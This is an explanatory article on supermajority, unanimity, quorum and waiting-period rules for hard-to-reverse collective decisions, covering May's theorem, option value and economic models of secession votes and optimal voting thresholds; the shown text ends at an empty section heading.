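# Supermajority, unanimity and waiting-period rules for irreversible collective choices

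## The rules and what they require

Groups make most decisions by simple majority, where a proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against. For some decisions, parliaments, electorates and federations often require a larger share of the vote, the agreement of every member, or a delay before anything happens. Such rules are common for decisions that would be hard to undo, such as amending a constitution, seceding from a country or ratifying a treaty. They are contested because they make good changes harder as well as bad ones. A newer question is whether the procedures for choosing an AI system's values should include such rules.

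A supermajority rule requires a set share of the vote above one half, such as 60% or two thirds. Under unanimity, every voter, or every member with a veto, must agree. A double majority rule requires a majority of all voters and a majority of regions or member states. A quorum is the minimum turnout for a vote to count. A waiting period is a fixed interval between proposing, approving and carrying out a decision. Double passage requires a proposal to be approved twice, usually with an election in between. Lawyers call a provision entrenched when any of these rules makes it harder to change than ordinary law.

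The Swedish examples below come from *The Instrument of Government* (2024), an English text of Sweden's main constitutional law. *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums* (Qvortrup and Trueblood, 2023) collects the referendum provisions.

| Rule | A real provision |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | Sweden: the opinion of more than half of those voting is the decision of parliament |
| Supermajority | Montenegro, 2006: independence needed the approval of at least 55% of voters |
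| Unanimity | European Union: on certain sensitive matters all member states must agree |
| Double majority | Switzerland: certain proposals need a majority of those who vote and a majority of the cantons |
| Quorum | Lithuania: a mandatory referendum counts only if more than half of registered citizens take part |
| Waiting period | Sweden: if ten members so move, parliament must hold a bill restricting certain rights for at least twelve months |
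| Double passage | Sweden: a constitutional amendment needs two matching votes of parliament, with an election between them |

Real provisions usually combine several of these elements. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* distinguishes additive combinations, where a proposal must meet every requirement, from alternative ones, which offer more than one route. Sweden's waiting period is alternative, since the parliament (the Riksdag) can skip the twelve months if five sixths of those voting agree. Sweden's amendment rule is becoming more additive. From 1 April 2027, an amendment will need the votes of at least half of all members (175 of 349) before the election and at least two thirds (233) after it, according to the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026).

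### Two thirds of what?

The new Swedish thresholds are shares of all members, while the old rule counted only those who voted. In *Absolute Voting Rules*, the legal scholar Vermeule (2005) pointed out that a required share has no definite meaning until the rule also specifies what it is a share of. That can be the votes cast, the members present or the whole membership, which in a referendum means all registered voters.

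One of Vermeule's examples is a body of 100 members in which 40 vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 do not vote. Suppose 15 of the non-voters are present and the other 25 are absent.

| Counted over | Number counted | Share voting yes | Yes votes needed for more than half | Yes votes needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 60 | 66.7% | 31 | 40 |
| Members present | 75 | 53.3% | 38 | 50 |
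| All members | 100 | 40% | 51 | 67 |

The same 40 yes votes are a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, a bare majority of those present and a minority of the membership. The proposal would pass under a rule of "two thirds of votes cast" but fail under a rule of "more than half of all members", which is the stricter rule in this case.

The rows differ in the effect of not voting. If only votes cast count, people who abstain are left out of the calculation. If all members count, the number of yes votes needed stays at 51 or 67 however many people vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If only members present count, staying in the room without voting also has the effect of a no vote, but leaving the room does not. The United States Senate uses this last method for treaties, which need the votes of two thirds of the senators present.

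A voting threshold can be a share of everyone entitled to vote or only of the votes cast, and drafters do not always say which. The United States Constitution lets Congress propose amendments when "two thirds of both Houses" think it necessary. When the Senate voted on the Twelfth Amendment, 22 of its 34 members voted for, 10 voted against and two did not vote. The 22 votes were more than two thirds of the 32 cast, but one short of two thirds of all members. The amendment is part of the Constitution today, so the more lenient count prevailed. In the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union, the law required only a majority of votes cast. Qvortrup and Trueblood quote a figure of 36% for the winning side's share of eligible voters.

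Some rules use two bases at once. Karpmyr (2026), in *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar*, reported that from January 2027 the Swedish parliament will be able to dismiss an ombudsman who has lost its confidence only if three quarters of those voting and more than half of all members (at least 175) support it. If more than 233 members vote, the three-quarters requirement is harder to meet. If fewer vote, the 175-vote requirement is harder. The combination stops a large majority of a thinly attended session from acting for the whole parliament.

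A quorum serves a similar purpose more crudely, because it depends on how many people take part and not on how they vote. Vermeule shows that this can give little protection. If 51 of 100 members make a quorum and only votes cast count, 26 members can carry a measure against 25, even if the other 49 would all have opposed it. A turnout quorum can also reward opponents for staying at home. With 100 registered voters and a quorum of half, a proposal that gets 45 yes votes and 10 no votes passes, because turnout is 55. If the 10 opponents do not vote, turnout is 45 and the proposal fails.

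The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommends against turnout quorums in referendums because they treat abstainers like people who vote no. It also recommends against approval quorums, which require yes votes from a minimum share of registered voters. Qvortrup and Trueblood disagree on both. They think it is fair to ask whether enough people actively supported the change when the question is constitutional and the result is binding. They also argue that a proposal that fails for lack of support has a different political meaning from one that voters reject. Their point about meaning is reasonable, but quorums still give opponents an incentive to stay at home.

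### What happens when nothing passes

Every rule for a yes-or-no vote also needs a status quo, the outcome that holds if the proposal does not pass. The status quo matters only in a tie under simple majority, but under a two-thirds rule it wins whenever support is between one half and two thirds. A rule's status quo bias is this added difficulty of making a change.

Supermajority rules usually protect the status quo, but Goodin and List (2003) observe in *Special Majorities Rationalized* that a rule can protect any option in this way. In Sweden, the Speaker proposes a candidate for prime minister, who takes office unless more than half of all members (at least 175) vote against. A candidate can therefore succeed with far fewer than 175 votes in favour, and abstaining helps the candidate. Denmark has a comparable rule for bills that go to a referendum. A bill becomes law unless a majority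 of those voting reject it and that majority makes up at least 30% of the electorate. Under both rules, inaction leads to change. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which outcome gets this advantage, and critics of supermajorities object that the decision is often arbitrary.

### May's theorem

The best-known formal argument for simple majority makes clear what is at issue. The mathematician May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, asked what a fair rule for choosing between two options should look like. He set four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states as follows, in slightly more technical language:

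- Universal domain: the rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: if voters exchange ballots with one another, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: when a voter moves towards an option, the move never counts against that option, and if there was a tie, it breaks the tie in the option's favour.

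May proved that simple majority is the only rule for two options that meets all four conditions, which include treating voters alike, treating the options alike and responding to every added vote.

Hansen (2009) sets out the short proof in *Kenneth O. May*. By anonymity, only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the rule picked the first option when the sides were equal, neutrality would require the second option to win once every voter switched sides. But the totals would be unchanged, so the result could not change either. Equal numbers must therefore produce a tie. One more vote for an option breaks the tie in its favour, and further votes for it cannot undo the win. So the option with more votes always wins, which is simple majority rule.

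An ordinary supermajority rule is not neutral between change and the status quo. If 100 people vote under a two-thirds rule, with 60 for a change and 40 against, the status quo stays. If everyone switches sides, so that 40 are for the change and 60 against, the status quo still stays. Sixty people are therefore enough to block a change but not to pass one. The other conditions still hold, since each ballot has the same weight and an extra yes vote never harms the proposal.

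A group can keep neutrality and still demand a large majority, but some votes will then end in deadlock. Under what Goodin and List call a symmetrical rule, keeping the present arrangement needs two thirds of the vote, just as changing it does. Neither 60 to 40 nor 61 to 39 settles the question, so the rule no longer responds to every added vote. Goodin and List prove that no rule can let a minority block a decision, treat both options alike and avoid deadlock when one side has more votes. For questions that cannot stay open, the group needs a second procedure, and Goodin and List suggest leaving the matter to courts or to the member states of a federation.

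Another drawback of double majorities is that they do not treat voters quite alike either. In an example with nine voters in three regions of three, a proposal needs five votes in all and a majority in two regions. It passes if five yes votes split 3, 2 and 0 across the regions, but fails if they split 3, 1 and 1, because only one region then has a majority. Bartholdi et al. (2021) study systems that group voters in this way and replace May's anonymity with a weaker condition, under which no single voter has a special role. A double majority of equal-sized regions can meet this condition, but where regions differ in size, a voter in a small one has more influence over the regional count.

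The theorem shows which rule follows from its conditions but not whether a group should accept them, so it does not settle how much the loss of neutrality matters. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* argues that a breach of neutrality only creates a duty to justify the advantage that one option receives. Criminal juries, for example, do not treat conviction and acquittal alike, and few people think they should. This argument seems right, though it leaves defenders of each supermajority rule to explain why the particular option it favors deserves protection.

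May's theorem also covers only two options, so it applies to a vote on whether to secede but not to a choice among five draft constitutions. Goodin and List's *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* extends it to more than two options when each person casts a single vote. The rule that then meets the conditions is plurality, under which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority.

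### Degrees of irreversibility

Supermajority rules need a justification, and one possible justification is that one of the two options is irreversible. Strictly, an irreversible choice is one that nobody can undo, but in practice the term also covers choices so difficult or expensive to undo that nobody expects it to happen. Few collective decisions are irreversible in the strict sense, and most fall somewhere on a scale of how hard they are to undo.

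Ordinary statutes are easy to reverse, since the majority that passed one this year can repeal it next year. A time limit makes reversal easier still, because the law lapses unless somebody acts. The Swedish constitution reflects this by exempting bills that prolong an existing law by two years or less from its twelve-month waiting period for laws that restrict rights. Even a very serious decision can be easy to reverse. Under an amendment that Sweden adopted in November 2026, parliament may by a qualified majority give the government special powers to make rules in a grave peacetime crisis. Parliament can withdraw the powers at any time, as the Riksdag's *KU säger ja till grundlagsändring om stärkt konstitutionell beredskap* (2026) explains. A decision's importance is therefore separate from its irreversibility, and either may be the reason for a high threshold.

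Constitutional amendments are harder to undo, and how much harder depends on the rule for repeal, which may differ from the rule under which the amendment passed. In the same month, the Swedish parliament gave its final approval to a constitutional right to abortion (Riksdag, *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association*, 2026), before the stricter thresholds took effect. A later parliament that begins the process of removing the right after April 2027 will need 233 of 349 votes at the second passage, so the amendment will be harder to reverse than when it passed, even though its content will be the same.

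Secession is harder to reverse because a vote alone cannot undo it. An electorate can leave a state by its own majority if the law permits, but it can rejoin only if the state agrees to take it back. No later decision can reverse a physical loss, such as the death of an executed prisoner.

Often only one of the two options is hard to undo. A region that votes to stay can usually vote again in ten years, but one that leaves may not get to choose again. Staying therefore has what economists call option value, because it lets people decide later, when they may know more. But refusing a change can also be hard to undo, since an offer of membership may lapse, or a danger that a treaty was meant to prevent may arrive while the signatories wait for the last vote.

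## Why an option that cannot be undone changes the case for simple majority

May's theorem concerns a single vote between two options. Most democratic votes belong to a series, so people who lose one can hope to win a later one. Choosing an irreversible option can end the series, which weakens one reason for the losers to accept the result. Everyone also loses the value of being able to wait and decide with more information.

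### Why the losing side accepts a vote

In the early 1980s, West German protesters opposed nuclear power stations and new missiles that elected majorities had approved. Guggenberger and Offe (1983), in *Politik aus der Basis*, asked why such a minority should obey the majority. Part of their answer was that majority decisions are always open to revision. Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, drew on Offe's work to argue that an outvoted minority is more likely to accept a decision it expects to be reversible, because it may one day be the majority itself.

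A majority that does something permanent takes this prospect away. Guggenberger and Offe wrote that even in a majority democracy nobody may "change the world" with 51% of the vote. One of their examples was the people around Wyhl, on the upper Rhine, who feared that a planned nuclear plant would industrialise the region for their children and grandchildren. They argued that a majority endangers the peace the constitution is meant to secure if it irreversibly damages what a minority regards as the basis of its normal life. They supported majority rule and proposed no voting threshold, but they wanted majorities to leave certain things alone.

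Vobruba adds that a minority is also more likely to accept defeat if its interests are close to the majority's, and if its members do not all live in one territory. A vote on secession often fails to meet all three conditions, since the result is hard to reverse, the stakes are high and opponents may be concentrated in one part of the region. These are hypotheses about behaviour, not findings, but they help to explain why the losing side may be less willing to accept a narrow result on secession than on a tax.

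In *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, Andrae (2017) distinguishes revising a law, which a later majority can do, from reversing its consequences, which it may be unable to do. A parliament that approved nuclear power can later vote to give it up, but somebody will still have to store the waste for ten thousand years. The prospect of winning a later vote offers the losers little if that vote can change only the law. Andrae extends the argument to future generations, who live with the consequences of a vote they had no part in.

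One difficulty with the argument from irreversibility is that almost any decision takes something away for good. Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. The argument therefore has to be about losses that are large as well as lasting, and people will disagree about which ones qualify. It also doesn't establish how large a majority to require. Under a two-thirds rule, a third of the voters can still lose permanently. Guggenberger and Offe give a reason for caution, but a group choosing a threshold needs some way to weigh the benefits of waiting against the drawbacks.

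### Option value

Economists developed a method for making irreversible decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an area that a government could either preserve or irreversibly develop, without knowing how much people would value it later. The economist Henry considered the same problem that year. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) summarises the result that a decision-maker who ignores the chance to learn more will understate the benefit of preservation and be too inclined to develop at once.

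Suppose a government can dam a valley now or in the next period, and the dam yields a benefit of 10 in each period. Without a dam, the valley is worth 8 in this period and either 2 or 16 in the next, with equal chances. The government will learn which before it has to choose again.

| Plan | This period | Next period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Never build | 8 | 9 | 17 |
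| Wait, then build in any case | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Wait, then build only if the valley is worth 2 | 8 | 13 | 21 |

The last plan yields 13 in the next period because the government gets either 10 from the dam or 16 from the valley. A government that overlooks this plan compares 20 with 18 and builds now. The difference of 3 between the two plans that involve waiting is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. It arises because the government can use the new information only if it has not already built. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, since the table uses plain averages.

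In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) distinguishes quasi-option value from a related quantity that the economists Dixit and Pindyck developed for business investments. The distinction matters because a positive quasi-option value does not mean waiting is best. If the valley were worth only 6 in this period, waiting to learn would be worth 19 in total, so the government should build now, even though the quasi-option value would still be 3.

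Waiting also has to bring information to be worthwhile. If the government would learn nothing by the next period, waiting would be worth 18 and building 20. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise says that delay gains nothing when ignorance cannot be resolved.

Option value can also favour action. Fisher and Hanemann apply the idea to lake pollution, where inaction is the irreversible choice. If an authority treats sewage and later learns that the lake was never in danger, it can stop. If it does not treat the sewage and the trout die out, it may be unable to bring them back. A supermajority requirement for building the treatment plant would therefore protect the wrong option. The case for a high threshold depends on which option is harder to undo, not on which is the status quo.

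### Repeated votes

Secession votes and constitutional referendums can be repeated, which favours the irreversible option because it has to win only once. If each vote independently has a 20% chance of passing that option, the status quo has an 80% chance of surviving one vote and about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of surviving five. The irreversible option therefore has about a 67% chance of passing at some point in five votes, and about 89% in ten.

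If a reversible change has a 20% chance of passing at each vote, the chance that it is in force after the fifth vote is still 20%, because the most recent vote decides. An irreversible change needs to pass only once, so its chance over five votes is 67%. A higher threshold can offset some of this advantage. If it cuts the chance of passing at each vote from 20% to 5%, the chance over five votes falls from 67% to 23%.

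The calculation depends heavily on the votes being independent. If nobody ever changed their mind, all five votes would have the same result, and the chance that the irreversible option passes would stay at 20% however often people voted.

### A model of leaving and remaining

In *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) combine repeated votes with option value. In their model, a very large electorate chooses in each period between REMAIN and LEAVE. There is another vote in the next period if REMAIN wins, but a LEAVE win is final.

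Temporary circumstances, such as a recession or a refugee crisis, divide the voters in each period into people who would gain from being out and people who would lose. In that period, being out is worth 1 to a gainer and 0 to a loser, while being in is worth 1/2 to everybody. The share of gainers, p, takes a new value each period that does not depend on earlier ones, and individuals change sides too. These payoffs keep fluctuating after a country leaves, so a country that leaves at a good moment must also live through the bad ones.

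The model also includes a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the future counts. With δ = 0.9, a benefit next period counts for 90% of the same benefit now.

Moldovanu and Rosar first consider an imaginary planner who wants the highest average payoff. In the current period, leaving yields p on average and remaining yields 1/2. If a country could leave and rejoin freely, the planner would choose LEAVE whenever p was above 1/2. The majority would make the same choice, so simple majority is the ideal rule when the choice is reversible.

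If leaving is final, remaining also has an option value. Call it Δ*. The planner now leaves only if p is at least

p* = 1/2 + Δ*

To find Δ*, compare a country that is still in at the start of the next period with one that has already left. If the first country then decides to leave as well, the two are in the same position and the option was worth nothing. If it decides to remain, it gains 1/2 − p in that period, which may be a negative amount, and it keeps an option worth Δ*. Averaging over all the values that p may take, and discounting by one period, gives

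Δ* = δ × the average of max(0, Δ* + 1/2 − p)

The equation has a simple solution if every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Write c for the cutoff p*, so that Δ* is c − 1/2. The average on the right is then c²/2, and the equation becomes c − 1/2 = δc²/2. Its solution between 0 and 1 is

c = (1 − √(1 − δ))/δ

| Discount factor δ | Option value Δ* | Cutoff p* | Chance that one vote reaches the cutoff |
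|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 59% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 76% | 24% |
| 0.99 | 0.41 | 91% | 9% |

If δ = 0.9 and 60% of people would gain from being out in a given period, leaving would raise that period's average payoff from 0.5 to 0.6. It would also give up an option worth 0.26, so the planner remains. The cutoff still allows the country to leave, but only when a large majority gains. The chance of leaving is 24% in each period, or about 75% within five votes.

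Simple majority does not produce this result. A gainer gets 1 from being out and 1/2 from being in, so leaving brings an immediate gain of 1/2, which is more than the option value in every row of the table. All gainers therefore vote to leave and all losers vote to remain, and the country leaves the first time p reaches 50%. If the rule instead requires a share of p* to leave, the same votes produce the planner's decision. The supermajority makes up for the option value, which everyone has but which is too small to change any gainer's vote. For reforms that can be undone, by contrast, Fernandez and Rodrik found that simple majority is biased towards the status quo.

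A threshold can also be too high. In the uniform case with δ = 0.9, a requirement above about 91% gives a lower average payoff than simple majority, because the country misses too many good opportunities to leave.

### Leaving because others are expected to leave

Support averages 50% in the uniform case. If the average is lower, leaving may be a mistake at any time, even when everybody would gain from it today. In one of Moldovanu and Rosar's examples, the average share of gainers is about 43%, so being out is worth 0.07 less than being in during an average future period. With δ = 0.9, the future losses add up to 0.64 in present terms, more than the 0.5 that a gainer can get by leaving now. Gainers, losers and the planner therefore all prefer remaining forever to leaving.

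The country can still leave under simple majority. A gainer who expects it never to leave compares 0.64 with 0.5 and votes to remain. But a gainer may instead expect other people to vote for whatever suits them in the current period. In the example, gainers have a majority 40% of the time, so the country will probably leave before long whatever happens today. Remaining now then secures only a few more periods inside, which are worth 0.31, less than the 0.5 from leaving. The gainer therefore votes to leave, as do others who reason the same way, and their votes make the expectation come true. Economists call such a self-confirming pattern of behaviour an equilibrium. This case has a good one, in which the country remains, and a bad one, in which it leaves.

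| What a gainer expects of future votes | Future benefit of remaining today | Immediate gain from leaving | The gainer's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will vote to leave | 0.64 | 0.50 | Remain |
| Gainers will vote to leave, and 50% is enough | 0.31 | 0.50 | Leave |
| Gainers will vote to leave, but 80% is needed | 0.51 | 0.50 | Remain |

The last row shows how a supermajority rule can remove the bad equilibrium. Gainers seldom make up 80% of the electorate, so remaining today probably means remaining for a long time, which is worth more than the immediate gain from leaving. Even gainers who expect each other to vote for their short-term interest will therefore vote to remain, so that expectation cannot come true. In this example, any threshold above about 79% has this effect. Lower supermajorities leave the bad equilibrium in place but make it less harmful, because the country takes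 longer to leave.

The loss from the bad equilibrium is much larger when the future counts for more. Under simple majority with δ = 0.9, the loss is about 0.4 times the difference between a gainer's and a loser's payoff in a single period. With δ = 0.99 it is about 6.8 times that difference, and it grows without limit as δ approaches 1. This effect could not appear in Messner and Polborn's earlier two-period model of waiting and voting, because that model gave the present and the future equal weight.

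The worst-case loss is smaller when the threshold is too high. Moldovanu and Rosar prove that, if leaving is beneficial on average, the loss from too high a threshold tends to a value below 1 as δ approaches 1. This is partly because a country that wrongly remains can correct its mistake at a later vote, while one that wrongly leaves cannot. Voters also look ahead. When the threshold is so high that the country might be stuck inside for a long time, some people who would lose from leaving today vote to leave anyway because they expect to gain later.

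That second mechanism depends on people voting to leave despite an immediate loss because a future ballot might fail, and few are likely to do so. Without their votes, a requirement close to unanimity could keep a country inside for a very long time and do it considerable harm. The asymmetry is more convincing for moderate supermajorities, where the next good opportunity to leave is not far off. It also compares only worst cases, so a group that knows leaving is probably beneficial has less reason to err on the side of a high threshold.

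### Making a decision to remain final as well

Moldovanu and Rosar also consider a rule that treats the two sides more evenly. With a 60% threshold, for example, the country leaves or remains for good only if at least 60% vote for that option. Any result in between keeps the country in for now and leads to another vote.

This resembles the symmetrical rule that Goodin and List described, except that it leads to a new vote instead of deadlock. Nigel Farage, a leading campaigner for Brexit, suggested something similar in May 2016, when he said that a 52–48 win for Remain would be "unfinished business" but that a two-thirds majority would end the matter.

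If leaving is always a mistake and the future counts for enough, the two-sided rule removes the bad equilibrium at any threshold. If people expected the country to leave eventually, then in periods when most of them would lose from leaving, everyone would want to vote to remain permanently, to prevent a later mistake. In other periods, those who would gain from leaving know that this opportunity is likely to come. Remaining today could therefore lead to remaining permanently, rather than just delaying departure, so they vote to remain too. The expectation that the country will leave therefore cannot come true. In the example with 43% average support, this reasoning works once δ is above about 0.92. The exact threshold then matters much less than under the one-sided rule, which helps a group that must write its rules before it knows the circumstances.

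The rule is less attractive if leaving would sometimes be right. The planner then wants to keep the question open, but a large vote to remain could close it for good. Moldovanu and Rosar show that voters can avoid this, but only if they coordinate in an implausible way. In a period when 30% of people would gain from leaving, two in seven of the others would also have to vote to leave, bringing the leave vote to exactly half, so that neither side reached the threshold. In practice, those who would lose from leaving would probably vote to remain, and the country could lose an option it should have kept.

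The two-sided rule also works only if a country can commit to remaining, as Moldovanu and Rosar acknowledge, and people must believe that commitment. A country that has voted to remain "for ever" can still hold another referendum unless its constitution or political custom prevents it, and a later majority may change either. In practice, the rule may therefore amount to a long ban on new votes, with only part of the effect the model predicts.

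### Testing the assumptions

The model divides voters into people with much to gain and people with much to lose. In a period when 60% would gain, the median voter is a gainer with a payoff of 1 from being out, although the average payoff is only 0.6. Simple majority follows the median voter, who is more eager to leave than the average justifies. Moldovanu and Rosar test their result by adding moderate voters. If the moderates' payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a supermajority is still best at every level of polarisation. If most moderates are close to indifferent, simple majority is best when only 20% of the electorate is polarised, because the median voter is then more cautious than the planner, but a supermajority is best again when 50% or more is polarised. The argument for a supermajority is therefore stronger for questions that split an electorate into opposed camps than for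 those on which most people have mild views.

The model's planner is a utilitarian who adds up everyone's payoffs, and each gainer gains exactly as much from leaving as each loser loses. If losers had more at stake, the planner would want a supermajority even for a reversible decision. If gainers had more at stake, the planner would want to let a minority take the country out, which is rarely acceptable in politics. The thresholds in the tables therefore depend on the assumption of equal stakes as well as on irreversibility. People who think a majority has a right to decide, whatever the sum of payoffs, will not regard those thresholds as binding. Guggenberger and Offe's argument does not depend on the sum either, since it concerns what the outvoted can reasonably accept.

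The most important assumption is that support varies independently from one period to the next. Moldovanu and Rosar relax it for individuals by making today's gainers more likely than others to gain again tomorrow, while the total share of gainers fluctuates as before. Gainers then have even more reason to leave at once, and supermajority rules become more important. Under simple majority, voting for short-term interest can even displace the good equilibrium, although everyone agrees that remaining forever would be better.

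If preferences are fully persistent, so that the same people always gain and the same people always lose, simple majority is best again. Suppose 55% of the electorate gain from leaving now and will gain in every later period. Waiting would reveal nothing new and would forgo a net gain of 0.05 per person in each period. Being able to reverse the decision would do little for the other 45%, because they would lose every later vote too. Their complaint would be that they are a permanent minority, which is a problem for majority rule even when decisions can be undone.

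Support for real decisions of this kind lies between these extremes, and the model does not cover a total share that changes slowly. Varying the length of a period gives one indication of how much this matters. In the uniform case, with the future discounted by 5% a year, the cutoff is 82% if support takes a completely new value every year (δ ≈ 0.95), but 62% if it does so only every ten years (δ ≈ 0.61).

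## How high a supermajority should be

Moldovanu and Rosar calculated cutoffs from 59% to 91%, depending on how much weight the future is given. A group that accepts the case for a supermajority therefore still has to choose a number. Researchers have derived thresholds from the sizes of gains and losses, what voters expect to learn, the risk that majority votes will cycle among the options, and how harmful mistakes would be.

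### Equal and unequal stakes

The usual starting point is a 1969 result in favour of simple majority. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* (Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the political scientist Rae showed simple majority is the best rule for a person who does not yet know which side of future votes they will be on, when gains and losses are symmetrical, and that Taylor generalised the result in the same year.

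Suppose 100 people vote on a change that would make each of them either gain 1 or lose 1. The change produces a net gain of 20 if 60 people gain and 40 lose, and a net loss of 10 if 45 gain and 55 lose. A simple majority rule passes exactly the changes that produce a net gain. A two-thirds rule would block every change with 51 to 66 supporters, even though each such change does more good than harm.

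The answer is different if losers lose more than gainers gain. Let G be the average gain, L the average loss and s the share of people who gain. The change is worthwhile if sG is greater than (1 − s)L, which means that

s > L/(G + L)

Malyshev (2019), in *Optimal majority threshold in a stochastic environment*, proved that this threshold is best whenever people's gains and losses are drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever its shape.

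| Average loss compared with average gain | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% |
| Equal | 50% |
| One and a half times as large | 60% |
| Twice as large | 67% |
| Three times as large | 75% |
| Nine times as large | 90% |

The threshold only has to reflect how much each person who loses should count. It doesn't depend on the number of voters, or on how likely people are to lose, because the vote itself will show how many do.

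Malyshev also shows that simple majority rule can leave voters worse off than if they had rejected every proposal. In an example with 21 voters and normally distributed gains and losses, this happens over a range of conditions in which proposals are somewhat harmful on average. Malyshev calls this a "pit of losses", and a group that uses the best threshold always avoids it.

Irreversibility and unequal stakes are separate reasons for a high threshold, and a group may have both. Irreversibility does not by itself change the ratio of L to G, because a permanent change prolongs both gains and losses, but it makes everyone give up the option value of waiting. If that value is v for each person, the change is worthwhile only if s is greater than (L + v)/(G + L). When G and L are both 1/2, this is the cutoff that Moldovanu and Rosar found, 1/2 plus the option value. If losses are twice as large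 as gains (L = 2 and G = 1) and v is 0.3, the option value raises the threshold from 67% to 77%.

An experiment by Engelmann and colleagues suggests that people grasp the principle of unequal stakes but apply it too weakly. Before learning their own stakes, 130 participants in Nuremberg saw what a change might be worth to each member of a group of five and said how many yes votes the group should require. In one of the 21 cases, each member had a two-thirds chance of gaining €1.50 and a one-third chance of losing €4. The best rule in that case is four votes out of five, because three gainers would win €4.50 in total while two losers would lose €8.

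The participants raised the requirement when losses were larger, but not by enough. Where unanimity was best, they required 3.9 of the five votes on average and chose unanimity only 48% of the time. If everyone had voted for their own interest, these choices would have cost the groups more than a third of the money they could have earned. Only one participant chose the best rule in all 21 cases. Of the others, only 4% chose majority rule more than half the time, so they were not simply attached to it.

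Engelmann and colleagues conclude that voters give minorities too little protection, even when they do not know whether they will be in the minority. But when the gains were so large that a single yes vote should have been enough, participants asked for too many, 2.3 on average. They seem to have avoided extreme rules in general. They also asked for more votes when losses were more likely, although this should have made no difference. People who write constitutions may well do worse because, unlike the participants, they do not know the exact stakes or their probabilities.

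### Voters who learn their interests over time

Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, derive a supermajority rule without assuming that losses are larger than gains on average. In their model, a group votes on a project in the first of two periods. Each person knows whether they gain from it now, but has an even chance of gaining or losing in the second period, whether or not they gained in the first. In each period the project is worth 1 − c to a gainer and −c to everyone else, where c is a cost between 0 and 1. Approval in the first period is final. After a rejection, people learn their new interests and vote again under the same threshold.

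The group must set its threshold before it knows the cost of future projects, and all values of the cost, c, are equally likely. If the first vote were final either way, simple majority would be best. With a second vote to come, the best threshold is between 7/11 (63.6%) and two thirds, apart from rounding to whole votes.

This is because the threshold changes how people vote. The table shows each person's expected payoff over both periods in two examples for a large group.

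| Project and voter | Approve now | Wait, under simple majority | Wait, under two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good project (c = 0.2), voter loses today | 0.10 | 0.15 | About 0 |
| Bad project (c = 0.8), voter gains today | −0.10 | −0.15 | About 0 |

A higher threshold can make approval more likely. If the good project is approved, today's loser gets −0.2 now and 0.3 on average in the next period, for a net gain of 0.1. Under simple majority, a rejected project has about an even chance of passing next time, so waiting is worth about 0.15 and the loser votes no. Under a two-thirds rule, a rejected project would almost certainly fail again, because only about half of a large group gains in any period. Waiting is then worth almost nothing, so the loser votes yes. The good project therefore passes at once with everyone's support, while under simple majority only today's gainers support it.

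Today's gainers from the bad project expect it to leave them worse off over the two periods, but under simple majority they vote for it anyway. It may well pass next time whatever they do, so they prefer to have at least today's gain. Under a two-thirds rule, they no longer fear that it will pass later, so they vote no. Moldovanu and Rosar's voters reasoned in much the same way when they left because they expected others to leave later.

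Messner and Polborn also found that a group can be worse off for having the option to wait. A single person never is, because they can always ignore the option. In a group, each member has to reckon with how the others will use it. Messner and Polborn's formulas give these average payoffs for a group of 51:

| Procedure | Average payoff per person |
|---|---|
| One final vote, simple majority | 0.202 |
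| Option to wait, simple majority | 0.137 |
| Option to wait, two thirds | 0.188 |
| Option to wait, unanimity | 0.188 |

A two-thirds rule recovers most but not all of the loss. Messner and Polborn prove that in any group of more than five, even the best threshold with the option to wait is worse than a single final vote by simple majority. Keeping a question open therefore has a drawback that the usual argument about option value omits, since people may reject a good proposal today in the hope of a better moment.

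The table also gives a strong reason to require more than a simple majority, but hardly any reason to prefer 65% to 80%. Two thirds and unanimity differ by less than 0.001, while simple majority is far behind both. In a large group with independent interests, about half the people always gain, so any threshold well above half has nearly the same effect. But real support varies more than it does in this model, so a very high threshold would block more good projects in practice.

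Irreversibility matters less than one would expect. In an extension of the model, the group may be able to cancel the project in the second period, but only by the same majority it needs to approve one. The best threshold then lies between 7/11 and three quarters, even if cancelling is always possible. Because cancelling requires a supermajority, the first decision lasts, so people judge the project by its long-run value. Whether people's interests change matters more. The more closely their interests in the second period resemble those in the first, the closer the best threshold is to simple majority. Messner and Polborn think their model fits a decision to join the euro, whose effects on each person are uncertain at first, but not a vote on job quotas, where people already know whether they would benefit.

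The group does better still if it can set a different threshold for each vote. The best combination is close to simple majority at the first vote and at least 7/11 at the second. The low first threshold lets through projects that benefit a majority today. The high second threshold discourages people from waiting for a better moment, so the option to wait no longer does harm. Somebody would have to decide, though, whether a proposal is new or a reworded old one, and supporters of a rejected proposal would have an incentive to reword it to get the lower threshold again.

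### Majorities that go in circles

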